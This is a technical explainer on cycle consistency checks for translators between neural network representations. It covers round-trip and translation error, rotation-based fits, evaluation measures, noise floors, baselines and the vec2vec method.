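# Cycle consistency checks for translations between neural representations

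## What a round trip between two networks shows

A cycle consistency check tests a translator between two neural networks. The translator converts the vector of numbers that one network computes for an input into the vector that the other network would compute for the same input. The check consists of translating a vector from the first network to the second and back, then measuring how far the result is from the original. People test translation websites in much the same way when they cannot read the target language, and the two checks have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses.

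### Representations and translators

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes it to the next layer. The activations an input produces at a chosen layer are the network's *representation* of that input.

Two networks usually represent the same thing quite differently. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) illustrates this with two image classifiers of similar accuracy. One encodes "fluffy Persian cat" as 512 numbers that begin 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other as 2,048 numbers that begin −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Nothing in the two lists shows which number in one should be compared with which number in the other.

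The mismatch appears even between networks with the same architecture. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained the same small autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits. Its middle layer represented each image with only two numbers, so each run placed the digits on a plane. The distances between digits were about the same in every run, but their positions differed, roughly by a rotation or reflection. Random starting weights and the order of the training data are enough to cause this, because training constrains a network's outputs but leaves its internal coordinates largely free. For example, rotating every vector that a layer produces doesn't change the network's outputs if the next layer's weights undo the rotation.

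The usual measure of agreement between two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 English words from two standard sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, and found that the two vectors for the same word had an average similarity of 0.01. When they instead described each word by its similarity to 300 reference words, the average rose to 0.86. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports raw similarities between −0.03 and 0.04 for most pairs of models that turn texts into vectors, though a few pairs reach 0.38 to 0.68.

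In *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) built one model with two separate input pathways into a shared core and fed both pathways identical clips of human motion. A clip's vector from one pathway had the same clip's vector as its nearest neighbor from the other pathway only 5.9 to 17.7% of the time. After they fitted a linear calibration on 20,942 matched clips, this match rate rose above 99.6% on new clips. Both pathways had preserved nearly all the information needed to identify a clip, but their coordinates were not aligned.

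For two networks A and B, the *forward translator* F maps A's representations to B's, and the *return translator* G maps B's to A's. These maps can be very simple. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses affine maps, F(x) = xP + b, where x is A's vector, P is a matrix with one row for each number in A's vector and one column for each in B's, and b is a constant vector. G is also fitted, with its own matrix and constant vector, and need not be the exact inverse of F. If the two networks' vectors differ in length, no affine map between them has an exact two-sided inverse.

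### Two round trips and two kinds of error

There are two places to start. The *A-to-B-to-A trip* takes a representation x from A and computes G(F(x)). The *B-to-A-to-B trip* takes a representation y from B and computes F(G(y)). The *round-trip error* is the distance between what went in and what came back:

- A-to-B-to-A: ‖G(F(x)) − x‖
- B-to-A-to-B: ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

People generally want to know, though, whether F(x) is the vector that B itself would have produced. If x and y are the representations that A and B give to the same input, they form a *matched pair*, and the *translation error* is ‖F(x) − y‖. Jha and colleagues define a good translation by its closeness to the target model's own vector for the same text, and they describe cycle consistency as an "unsupervised proxy" for that comparison.

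The round trip can be a poor proxy, because it can make F look excellent even when the large model predicts much worse from F's output. Chen and colleagues ran a small language model up to a chosen layer, translated the vector at that point, let a larger model finish the computation, and measured its loss in predicting the next piece of text (lower is better). With Google's Gemma-2 models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the large model had a loss of 2.36 on its own and 3.28, or 39% higher, when given translated vectors from the small one. But when they translated the small model's vectors into the large model's space and back, and let the small model finish, the loss was 2.53, against 2.52 for the untouched small model.

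Part of the gap arises because the small model is weaker, which limits how well any translator can do. But the small model's own loss was 2.52, so its vectors did a good deal worse inside the large model than in the small one. The small model's weakness explains much more of the gap for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, where the translated vectors gave a loss of 3.08 in the larger model, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone. The A-to-B-to-A trip raised the loss by less than 1% for both pairs, even though only the GPT-2 translation kept almost all of the small model's predictive power.

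Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on matched pairs and added a penalty when F and G failed to undo each other, so they had partly trained for a good round trip. They also measured prediction loss, not the distance between vectors. Both choices limit what the experiment can settle, but the results still show that the starting model matters. Going from the large Gemma model to the small one and back raised the loss by 13%, while the trip in the other direction raised it by less than 1%.

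Brito and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained their motion model without any pairs, using only penalties on round trips. Direct retrieval of the corresponding clip stayed near zero, although a calibration fitted afterwards could again recover the relation almost perfectly. Using just 64 paired clips during training raised direct retrieval to between 88.4% and 90.3%.

### Why anyone uses the check

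Matched pairs are so informative that there is often no reason to use round trips. Someone who holds both networks, and has inputs that both accept, can get a matched pair by running each network once. Round trips are useful when that is impossible. Jha and colleagues consider a leaked database of text vectors from an unknown model, where the attacker has the vectors but neither the documents nor access to the model that encoded them. In other cases nobody can say what the right translation would be, as may happen when a goal has to be moved from one model of the world to another. A round trip needs only the two translators and vectors from one side, because it compares each vector with the result of translating it there and back.

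Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, illustrate the appeal of a round trip with a game between two players. The first knows only language A and sends a message through a machine translator to the second, who knows only language B. The second player can judge whether the message is a natural sentence in B, but not whether the translation is correct, because they can't see the original. A second translator then translates the message back into A, and the first player compares the result with the original. Although neither player knows both languages, together they get some evidence about both translators. Either player can start the game.

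Xia and colleagues trained translators between English and French by rewarding round trips that recovered the original sentence. They started from models that had learned from a tenth of the available 12 million sentence pairs. From French to English, the score for overlap with human translations rose from 22.27 to 27.50, about the same as the 27.49 that the ordinary method reached with all the pairs. The reward also included how natural the intermediate sentence was, so the improvement was not due to the round trip alone.

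Checking a translation by translating it back was popularized by Richard Brislin, who was not the first to use the method, in a 1970 article on questionnaires for cross-cultural research. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) examines that article at length. One bilingual person translates the text, another translates it back without seeing the original, and readers who know only the original language compare the two versions. Brislin recognized that the versions could match even if the translation was bad. Both translators might habitually pair words that are not equivalent (the example was "amigo" and "friend"), the second might make sense of a poor text, or the first might have kept so much of the source grammar that the text was easy to translate back but useless to its intended readers. *Unpaired Image-to-Image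 Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to images with CycleGAN, a system that can learn to turn horses into zebras from two unpaired collections of photographs. *CrossNet* (Sendik, Lischinski and Cohen-Or, 2019) then applied it to translators between the internal representations of two image networks.

### Cat, dog and wolf

A toy example shows what each round trip can and cannot detect. Suppose that A has three states: cat, dog and wolf. B also has three, but divides the animals differently: tabby, black cat and canine. F can send A's "cat" to only one state, in this case "tabby", and it sends both "dog" and "wolf" to "canine". G sends both of B's cat states to "cat", and "canine" to "dog". Suppose also that both networks receive the same four photographs.

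| Photograph | A-to-B-to-A trip | B-to-A-to-B trip | Does F's output match B's own state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | cat → tabby → cat | tabby → cat → tabby | Yes |
| Black cat | cat → tabby → cat | black cat → cat → **tabby** | No: B has "black cat" |
| Dog | dog → canine → dog | canine → dog → canine | Yes |
| Wolf | wolf → canine → **dog** | canine → dog → canine | Yes |

Translating A's representation of the wolf into B and back gives A's representation of a dog. This round trip exposes a *lost distinction*, which is a difference between two inputs that the source represents but the translation does not preserve.

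The same trip finds no error with the black cat. F translates A's "cat" as "tabby" in B, then G drops the coat colour again and returns "cat". The stripes are an *invented distinction*, a detail in a translation that nothing in the source representation determined, and G removed them before anyone compared the start and end of the trip. Only the trip from B reveals the problem. "Black cat" becomes "cat" and returns as "tabby", which shows that A does not represent coat colour, so any coat colour in F's output is a guess.

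The last column shows that either kind of error can occur without the other. For the wolf, F's output is exactly what B has for a wolf, so the translation error is zero even though the A-to-B-to-A trip fails. For the black cat, the trip succeeds but the translation is wrong. The black cat is arguably the worse case for someone who wants to use the translated state inside B, because it leaves B with false information, while the wolf's translation leaves B with as much as it could have had anyway.

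So a check needs both trips. The trip from B also cannot replace the trip from A, because "canine" comes back unchanged from B-to-A-to-B even though G translated it as "dog" when nothing in "canine" favors "dog" over "wolf".

### Why correct translators fail both trips

No choice of F and G can avoid the two failures in the table and still keep the meanings straight. G receives "canine" for both the dog and the wolf, and it can return only one answer. *An Asymmetric Cycle-Consistency Loss for Dealing with Many-to-One Mappings* (Gadermayr, Tschuchnig and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case. If several states in X correspond to a single state in Y, some return map makes the round trip from Y perfect, but no return map does the same for the round trip from X. In the toy case, A has several canine states for B's one, and B has several cat states for A's one, so a correct pair of translators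 must fail somewhere on both trips.

The size of the unavoidable error depends on the mix of inputs. If 30% of the photographs show dogs and 10% show wolves, the best G returns "dog" for both and is wrong on 10% of all photographs. With real vectors and error measured by squared distance, the best G returns a point three quarters of the way from wolf to dog, so every dog comes back slightly wrong too.

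Both round trips can still score perfectly when the translations are wrong. Suppose the forward translation sends "cat" to "canine", "dog" to "tabby" and "wolf" to "black cat", and G reverses each step. Every concept returns intact, but every translation is wrong. *Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) criticizes training on round trips for a similar reason, which is that the method ends up with an arbitrary one-to-one mapping where the true relation between two sets of images is many-to-many. Two perfect scores should raise suspicion if there is good reason to think that each network draws distinctions the other lacks.

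With real vectors, F can make the round trip succeed more subtly, by leaving a faint trace of the original in its output for G to pick up. Gadermayr and colleagues met this problem when translating scans of fat-infiltrated thigh muscle into healthy-looking ones. Many diseased scans correspond to one healthy scan, so penalizing errors on the round trip that starts from a diseased scan pushes F to leave remnants of the fat. They dropped that trip from training and kept the one that starts from healthy scans. The overlap between muscle areas derived from the translated images and those marked by hand then rose from 0.784 to 0.807 (1 would be perfect) for severely affected patients, with no significant difference for moderately affected ones. Zhu and colleagues had found a single direction insufficient for training CycleGAN, and Gadermayr and colleagues accept that this may hold when the relation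 is close to one-to-one. Both trips are still useful in a check, because an error that no translator could avoid is information about how the two networks differ.

Almahairi and colleagues instead put the surplus detail in a separate channel. In the toy case, F would translate "wolf" as "canine" and pass "wolf" to G through that channel. It would also take the cat's coat colour as an extra input instead of defaulting to tabby. Round trips can then be exact without scrambling meanings. But a good score with the extra channel doesn't show what information the translated state contains by itself. Measuring that requires repeating the round trip with the channel left blank.

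## Fitting the two translators and reading the error

A round-trip error near zero can be good evidence for a translation or no evidence at all, depending on how F and G were obtained. If G is the exact inverse of F, every vector comes back unchanged, even when the translation is bad. If G was fitted separately, without using F, the error is small only when F's outputs resemble B's own vectors closely enough for G to map them back. Readers therefore need to know how G was obtained before they can interpret a reported error.

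### Separate, joint and rotation-only fits

Separate fitting requires matched pairs (x, y) and treats the two directions as unrelated regression problems. F minimizes the mean squared distance between F(x) and y, and G minimizes the mean squared distance between G(y) and x. For affine maps, this is ordinary linear regression, run once in each direction. G is first applied to F's outputs during the cycle check.

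Joint fitting puts the round trip into the objective. Chen and colleagues summed four mean squared errors: F(x) against y, G(y) against x, and each of the two round trips against its starting point, with a weight α on the round trips. They settled on α = 1 after trying several values, and they report that the penalty made the translators more faithful. Maps that undo each other were also useful because they wanted to carry an analysis tool from the small model to the large one by translating the large model's vectors down, applying the tool, and translating the result back up. Sendik and colleagues, who had no matched pairs, gave their round-trip penalty six times the weight of the term that rewarded realistic images.

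A stricter option is to subtract each network's mean vector and then allow F only to rotate or reflect A's space. Such a map preserves lengths and angles, so it has far less freedom than a general linear map and needs fewer pairs to fit. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) studied models that represent images and texts in one space, such as CLIP. They found that a single rotation related two such models well, and that a rotation fitted on images alone also aligned the text vectors.

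*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) derives a formula for the best rotation. The rows of a matrix X are A's vectors, and the rows of Y are B's vectors for the same inputs. The product XᵀY measures how each coordinate of A varies with each coordinate of B. Its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, splits it into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch Σ gives the translator, F(x) = xUVᵀ.

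### Return maps that cannot fail

Fitting a rotation from B to A on the same pairs uses the product YᵀX, which equals VΣUᵀ. The return translator is therefore G(y) = yVUᵀ, and the round trip gives xUVᵀVUᵀ. Since VᵀV and UUᵀ are both the identity matrix, this equals x regardless of the data. Shuffling the pairs, so that A's vector for a cat sits next to B's vector for a truck, makes the translation worthless, but the round-trip error is still zero.

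Gupta and colleagues recognized this problem and fitted the two rotations on independent random subsets, each with 95% of the training pairs. After the round trip, the model classified images almost as accurately as before. But two such subsets share about 90% of all the pairs, so the two rotations were unlikely to differ much. The result shows that the estimated rotation is stable, but the direct comparisons with matched images and texts are much better evidence that it is correct. Fitting the rotations on disjoint halves would test stability more strictly, although a systematic mistake in the pairing would still produce the same wrong rotation in both halves.

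A loop through a third network is a more useful check because it can fail. The rotation from A to B followed by the rotation from B to C should equal the rotation fitted directly from A to C, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) uses this test to choose among candidate rotations between different people's data, because its fitting method gives different answers from different random starts. Its score for two rotations M and N in d dimensions is the trace of MᵀN divided by d, which is 1 for identical rotations and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Gupta and colleagues also compared composed rotations with direct ones and found that they performed almost equally well. However, a loop can pass this test even when some of its rotations are wrong. For example, if the rotation from A to B swaps cats and dogs and the rotation from B to C swaps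 them back, the composed rotation can still match a correct direct rotation from A to C.

When the networks differ in size, only one of the two round trips can have a nonzero error. Suppose that A has 512 coordinates and B has 768, as in one of Gupta and colleagues' comparisons. F is then a matrix T with 512 rows and 768 columns that embeds A's space in B's without stretching it, so TTᵀ is the identity. With Tᵀ as the return map, the A-to-B-to-A trip gives xTTᵀ = x, and again the error is zero whatever the data. The B-to-A-to-B trip gives yTᵀT, the part of y that lies in the 512-dimensional subspace where T put A's space. Its mean squared error is the variance of B's vectors in the remaining 256 dimensions. That can be worth knowing, but the error would be the same whether T put A's concepts in the right places within the subspace or scrambled them.

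Other invertible translators have the same defect. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026) describes a translator that moves the vector for a written character from one historical period to another along a learned flow. Running the flow backwards undoes the translation, so the round-trip loss measures little more than the accuracy of the numerical integration. To test whether two characters with vectors x and y correspond, the method therefore translates the observed vector y back and computes its distance from x, ‖G(y) − x‖, where y was not produced by F.

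### The linear case, worked through

For translators that can fail, we can relate the round-trip error to the translation error with a short calculation. We take one direction in A's space and one in B's, rescale the values along each to mean 0 and variance 1, and write r for their correlation across inputs. We use squared errors to keep the algebra simple.

1. F can only multiply x by some number f. The mean squared translation error is the average of (y − fx)², which equals 1 − 2fr + f². It is lowest at f = r, where it equals 1 − r².
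2. The same argument in the other direction shows that least-squares G also multiplies by r.
3. The round trip therefore turns x into r²x, and the mean squared round-trip error is (1 − r²)².

So the round-trip error is the square of the translation error. Because both lie between 0 and 1, the round-trip error is the smaller of the two.

| Correlation r | Translation error, 1 − r² | Round-trip error, (1 − r²)² | Round-trip error if G undoes F | Error of that G on B's real vectors, 1/r² − 1 |
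|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 0.0095 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0 | 10.1 |

The check understates translation error by the largest factor when the translators are good. At r = 0.95 the round-trip error is about a tenth of the translation error, while at r = 0.3 the two are nearly equal. A round trip can preserve 99% of the variance even when the translation gets only 90% of it right.

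The same holds for whole vectors. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard method, finds pairs of directions, one in each space, such that each direction correlates only with its partner. Separate least-squares maps act on each pair exactly as above. If the correlations differ between pairs, the average translation error is at most the square root of the average round-trip error, provided both averages are taken over the rescaled directions.

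The last two columns of the table show the result of fitting G to recover x from F(x) instead of from y. F still multiplies by r, but G now multiplies by 1/r. For any nonzero r, the round-trip error falls to zero in both directions, while the translation error doesn't change. At r = 0.3, the translation error is still 0.91, compared with 1 for always guessing the mean. Testing G on B's real vectors shows that it has become a poor translator. It magnifies everything in them by 3.3, including the part that has nothing to do with A, so its squared error is ten times that of guessing the mean.

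Joint fitting lies between these cases. For a single pair of directions, Chen and colleagues' objective with α = 1 is lowest when F and G both multiply by t, where 2t³ − t = r. At r = 0.7 this gives t = 0.935. The round-trip error drops from 0.26 to 0.016, and the translation error rises from 0.51 to 0.57. At r = 0.3 the round-trip error drops from 0.83 to 0.10, but the translation error rises to 1.19, which is worse than guessing the mean. The penalty can still be useful, because least squares shrinks uncertain translations towards the mean and the penalty restores much of their normal size. This may be why Chen and colleagues found it helpful. But after such training, the round-trip error is small partly because the training directly minimized it.

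Regularization, which penalizes large coefficients to limit overfitting, has the opposite effect. With a ridge penalty equal to a tenth of the variance, the translation error at r = 0.95 rises only slightly, from 0.0975 to 0.105. The round-trip error rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.0095 to 0.065, because the round trip applies the extra shrinkage twice. Two teams with almost equally good translators can therefore report very different round-trip errors.

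Linear translators trained only on the round trip learn no correspondence between the two networks. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, prove that the best solution only preserves the directions in which each network's vectors vary most. Training on the round trip does not determine how A's directions line up with B's.

They also tested nonlinear translators between three image models. They gave each model a sparse autoencoder, which describes a vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. To translate a vector, they encoded it with one model's encoder and rebuilt it from the other's dictionary. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean, nearly all the round trips scored between 0.4 and 0.6, including those of systems whose direct translations scored 0. The exception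 was a system trained on matched pairs to translate well, which scored 0.466 on direct translations but only 0.121 on round trips.

That last result differs from the linear case, where the round trip never scores worse than the translation in any direction. A likely reason is that G was fitted to B's real vectors and worked poorly on F's approximations of them. If so, the low score reflects a real weakness in G, but it matters little to someone who only wants to use F(x) inside B.

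A large error supports a firmer conclusion than a small one. Let L be the most by which G can stretch the distance between two vectors. Then for any matched pair

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ ≤ L‖F(x) − y‖ + ‖G(y) − x‖.

If the left side is large, at least one translator misses its target on this input, though perhaps because no translator could hit it, as with the dog and the wolf. *On Translation and Reconstruction Guarantees of the Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chakrabarty and Das, 2022) proves a related bound for whole distributions, in which the total round-trip discrepancy is at most twice the sum of the two translation discrepancies. Its measure compares collections of vectors, so it would not detect that two vectors had traded places. Under either bound, a small round-trip error does not imply that the translations are accurate.

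### Choosing a measure

The same pair of translators can look good by one measure and bad by another. For example, in a space with 100 directions of equal variance, one hypothetical round trip shrinks every direction to 9% of its size, as separate fitting does at r = 0.3. Another returns 99 directions perfectly but always gives the mean for the last one, which is the direction that separates dogs from wolves.

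| Measure | All 100 directions shrunk to 9% | One direction of 100 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error per direction | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Retrieval of the original, by cosine | always correct | almost always correct |
| Dog-or-wolf classifier, agreement before and after | 100% | 50% |

Squared error is the natural choice for fitting but is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on the scale and number of the coordinates. An error of 4 may be excellent for one layer and poor for another. If the encoder is trained along with the translators, the error can also reach zero because the encoder has learned to give every input the same vector, which makes every round trip trivially accurate. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* notes that its own training objectives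 permit this solution.

The *fraction of variance explained* removes the problem of scale. It equals one minus the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the mean. It is 1 for a perfect return, 0 for a return no better than the mean, and negative for anything worse. A network that gives every input the same vector has no variance to explain, so this measure reveals the collapse. Its weakness is that it weights directions in proportion to their variance. In the table, losing the difference between dogs and wolves lowers the score by one percentage point, and would lower it even less if that direction varied less than the others.

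*Cosine similarity* ignores length, so it gives a perfect score to a round trip that shrinks every vector to 9% of its original length. That may be acceptable if the next step also ignores length, as many search systems do, but it is misleading if the vector goes back into a network that is sensitive to length. If a network's vectors have a large mean, they all point roughly the same way, and even unrelated ones have a high cosine similarity. Subtracting the mean first avoids this.

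*Retrieval* tests whether the returned vector is closer to its original than to any other candidate. The usual measures are top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the original ranks first, and the mean rank of the original. Both depend on the candidates, since it is much harder to pick the original from ten thousand portraits than from ten unrelated photographs. Brito and colleagues searched among 4,384 motion clips, half of them mirror images of the other half. After one of their linear alignments, the mirror image of the right clip was retrieved in 48 of the 162 remaining errors, so almost a third of the errors were near misses. A high top-1 accuracy shows that the round trip preserved enough information to tell these particular candidates apart, which may be much less than the original vector held.

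*Classifier agreement* tests whether one chosen distinction survives translation. It measures how often a classifier trained on A's representations gives the same answer before and after the round trip. Only this measure detects the lost direction in the table, and only because the classifier was trained to identify wolves. Agreement should be compared with chance, since a translator that turns everything into a dog agrees 95% of the time on a collection with 95% dogs. Comparing overall accuracy before and after is a weaker test, because new errors can cancel out corrected ones.

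It makes sense to report the fraction of variance explained for the whole vector and classifier agreement for each distinction that matters to the application. Retrieval is also useful when the application is a search.

### The noise floor of random translators

Some translators involve chance. They produce a mean and a variance for each coordinate and then draw a random vector from that distribution. Such a translator cannot reach a round-trip error of zero even if it is right on average. Brito and colleagues derive the size of the effect. If a trip starts at z and returns a random vector z̃ with mean m(z) and covariance V(z), then

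E‖z − z̃‖² = ‖z − m(z)‖² + tr V(z).

The first term on the right is the error of the average return. The second term, the *noise floor*, is the trace of the covariance, which is the sum of the coordinates' variances. Their motion model uses 64 numbers per frame. If the noise in each had a standard deviation of 0.3, the floor would be 64 × 0.09 = 5.76, and vectors would typically come back at a distance of √5.76 = 2.4 from where they started, even if the average return was perfect.

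Each random step adds to the error. In Brito and colleagues' worked example, a motion that the model encodes and decodes once has a mean squared error of η²/(1 − η²) per coordinate, where η is the standard deviation of the noise. A motion that goes through the other encoding and back passes through two random steps, and its error is exactly twice as large. Neither error depends on whether the intermediate motion is correct.

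Sending the same vector through the round trip twice, with fresh randomness each time, gives an estimate of the floor without access to the translator's internals. The difference between two independent returns has twice the variance of a single return, so half the mean squared distance between them equals tr V(z). Subtracting this from the measured round-trip error leaves the error of the average return. If the two runs share a random seed, the floor will seem to be zero.

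Another way is to remove the randomness by passing only means from one translator to the next. This is convenient for comparing systems, and Brito and colleagues compare representations by their means. But if G is nonlinear, translating the mean generally gives a different result from averaging the translations. This method also tests a less noisy translator than the one in use. Anyone who will later feed single random draws into network B should report the error both with and without the noise.

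### Which translator lost the distinction

When the round trip fails, either F or G could have lost the information. A classifier trained on F's output usually shows which. Suppose that a classifier tells dogs from wolves in 95% of A's held-out representations, but in only 60% of the vectors that return from the round trip. The next step is to train a new classifier on the translations F(x) of some labelled photographs and test it on the translations of other photographs. If it reaches 94%, F preserved the difference in B and G lost it. If it reaches only 60%, F probably lost it.

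A new classifier trained on F's outputs can overstate how well F translates, because it can adapt to whatever F produces. If F shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its size without adding noise, the classifier can scale it up again. The check should therefore also include a classifier trained on B's own representations y and applied unchanged to F(x). If the new classifier succeeds and the one trained on y fails, F has kept the information but encoded it differently from B. The round trip can then be accurate even if B cannot use the translation.

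Chen and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, a family of small language models, show how far the two readings can differ. They translated the vectors of a model with 160 million parameters into the space of one with 70 million, then applied classifiers trained on the smaller model. Without retraining, the classifiers did clearly better than chance on most of eight datasets, but did poorly on those for programming code and for language. Retraining them on the translated vectors raised accuracy almost to the level achieved with the larger model's own vectors, including on those datasets. The translator had therefore preserved these distinctions, but along directions that the original classifiers did not use.

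It is worth checking whether B makes the distinction before attributing its loss to F. If a classifier trained on y cannot separate dogs from wolves either, the loss was unavoidable. The distinction can also seem absent at the midpoint but present at the end. Because G receives only F(x), the information must have been in F(x), and the midpoint classifier was too simple or had too few examples. A more flexible classifier may find what G used, perhaps a faint trace like those retained in Gadermayr and colleagues' muscle scans.

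### Running the check

**Round-trip error should be measured on inputs that were not used for fitting.** With fewer matched pairs than coordinates, unregularized linear regression can usually fit every pair exactly. F then sends each training x to its y, G sends it back, and the round-trip error on the training data is zero even if the pairs are shuffled. The split should keep each document or recording entirely on one side, because neighbouring words from one document or two versions of one recording are too alike to count as independent. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on 180,000 web texts and tested them on the next 1,000. Brito and colleagues kept each clip and its mirror image on the same side of the split. Choices such as the penalty weight or when to stop training need a separate validation set, because choosing the settings that do best on the test inputs is also a way of fitting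 to them.

The evaluator should freeze F and fit a new return translator G on real pairs (y, x) that were not used to fit F, with no round-trip term and no access to F's outputs. If the original pair of translators has a round-trip error of 0.01 and the new G gives 0.26, the original G had probably learned to compensate for F. If the translators are rotations, the new G should be a general linear map, since fitting another rotation would again largely guarantee a low round-trip error. The new G also needs enough data to translate B's real vectors well. Otherwise, its errors will be mistaken for F's. The same pairs should also be used to measure the translation error itself.

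**Report baselines alongside the score.** A few of them cost almost nothing:

- *The mean.* Returning A's mean vector every time gives a fraction of variance explained of 0.
- *Shuffled pairs.* Refit both translators after scrambling which x belongs to which y. Least-squares maps should then fail on held-out inputs. If the round trip still looks good, as it will with rotations, the check cannot detect a wrong translation. When Brito and colleagues shuffled their pairs, direct retrieval of the matching clip fell to 0.02% or less, about the level of chance.
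- *An untrained network.* Random weights also pass on a good deal of the input. With all 20,942 training pairs, Brito and colleagues' most flexible alignment found the right clip for 96% of clips with trained encoders and for 74% with untrained ones. With 256 pairs the figures were 67% and 7%. A good score from a flexible translator with plenty of data may therefore owe little to what the networks have learned.
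- *The best possible squeeze.* If B has fewer coordinates than A, no linear round trip from A can preserve more than A's leading principal components, as many as B has coordinates. The variance outside them is the lowest error that any linear pair could reach, so a measured error of 0.12 means something quite different when that limit is 0.11 than when it is 0.01.

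## Checking translators learned without matched examples

Someone who has only two unmatched collections of vectors, one from each network, can't refit G on real pairs, measure the translation error or shuffle the pairs. They also can't fit F by regression, because no vector in A's collection comes with a target in B's. They can still train F and G so that F's outputs, taken together, look like B's vectors and G can recover the originals from them. The round trip is then part of the training, so a low round-trip error after training may show little more than that the training worked.

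### CycleGAN's objective

Zhu and colleagues put both requirements into one formula for CycleGAN. It adds a *discriminator* for each collection, which is a network that estimates the probability that an item is a real member of the collection and not a translation. For the forward direction, the adversarial loss is

L_GAN(F, D_B) = E_y[log D_B(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_B(F(x)))].

Training adjusts the discriminator D_B to raise this value and F to lower it, which F can do by producing outputs that D_B rates as real. D_A and G have the same loss in the other direction. The round-trip loss adds up the absolute differences between coordinates:

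L_cyc(F, G) = E_x‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E_y‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁.

The full objective is L_GAN(F, D_B) + L_GAN(G, D_A) + λL_cyc, and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10 in all their experiments.

With the discriminators alone, F could assign outputs to inputs at random, since a reshuffled set of outputs looks just as real. Zhu and colleagues also found that such training often collapsed, with F giving the same output for every input. The round-trip loss penalizes collapse because G can't recover many different originals from one output. An F that copies its input unchanged would satisfy the round-trip loss, but a discriminator will reject it if the two collections look different. Even together, the losses don't determine which output belongs to which input. *Theoretical Insights into CycleGAN* (Sun, Shen and Feng, 2024) shows that the ideal loss can reach zero with maps that depend only on the shapes of the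 two distributions.

Researchers were trying similar methods on word vectors at about the same time. In 2017, Conneau and colleagues used adversarial training to build a makeshift bilingual dictionary and then fitted a rotation to it, as summarized in *Edeflip* (2025). Within a year, according to *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018), such methods had roughly caught up with those that started from a few thousand dictionary entries. Dar (2025) explains in *mini-vec2vec* that words are an easier case than longer texts because most words have a counterpart in the other language, while two collections of sentences may have no sentence in common.

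### How vec2vec works

The vec2vec method of Jha and colleagues translates between models that turn whole passages of text into vectors. Each network has an input adapter (I_A or I_B), which converts its vectors to a common format, and an output adapter (O_A or O_B), which converts them back. Between the adapters is a backbone T that both networks share. These parts combine into four maps:

- F(x) = O_B(T(I_A(x))), from A to B
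- G(y) = O_A(T(I_B(y))), from B to A
- R_A(x) = O_A(T(I_A(x))), from A back to A
- R_B(y) = O_B(T(I_B(y))), from B back to B

The *adversarial loss* L_adv uses four discriminators. Two evaluate F(x) and G(y), as in CycleGAN. The other two evaluate the backbone's output and train the backbone to make that output look the same whichever network a vector came from.

The *reconstruction loss* applies to vectors that pass through the backbone and return to their own space without visiting the other one:

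L_rec = E_x‖R_A(x) − x‖² + E_y‖R_B(y) − y‖².

The *round-trip loss* is CycleGAN's with squared distances:

L_CC = E_x‖G(F(x)) − x‖² + E_y‖F(G(y)) − y‖².

The *pairwise-geometry loss*, which Jha and colleagues call vector space preservation, concerns the dot products between vectors in a batch of n:

L_VSP = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [(xᵢ·xⱼ − G(yᵢ)·G(yⱼ))² + (yᵢ·yⱼ − F(xᵢ)·F(xⱼ))²].

The formula is puzzling as published because xᵢ and yᵢ come from different texts, so it compares the similarity of two texts with the similarity of two unrelated ones. As written, it would push all pairs of translations towards the same average similarity. The intended formula is probably (xᵢ·xⱼ − F(xᵢ)·F(xⱼ))², which compares the similarity of the same two texts before and after translation and also needs no matched pairs. In that form it is the only one of the four losses that directly penalizes F for changing which texts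 are close together.

The total is L_adv + λ_gen(λ_rec L_rec + λ_CC L_CC + λ_VSP L_VSP), where the λs are weights that the user has to choose.

### Results on familiar text

Jha and colleagues took short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Network A encoded one million passages and network B encoded a million different ones, so the training data contained no matched pairs. For the test, both networks encoded the same new texts, in batches of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if the nearest of B's vectors in the batch was the one for the same text. Random guessing would rank the correct vector about 4,096th on average.

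Across the 20 ordered pairs of five text models, vec2vec's top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. Six of these pairs are weak evidence because they are among GTE, E5 and Stella, which all build on the language model BERT and whose vectors already match almost perfectly without translation. For the other 14 pairs, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while vec2vec achieved mean ranks between 1.02 and 2.88. The translators also worked well on tweets but much less well on medical records. Translations to or from CLIP, which was trained partly on images, were far less accurate, with top-1 accuracy from 0.00 to 0.72.

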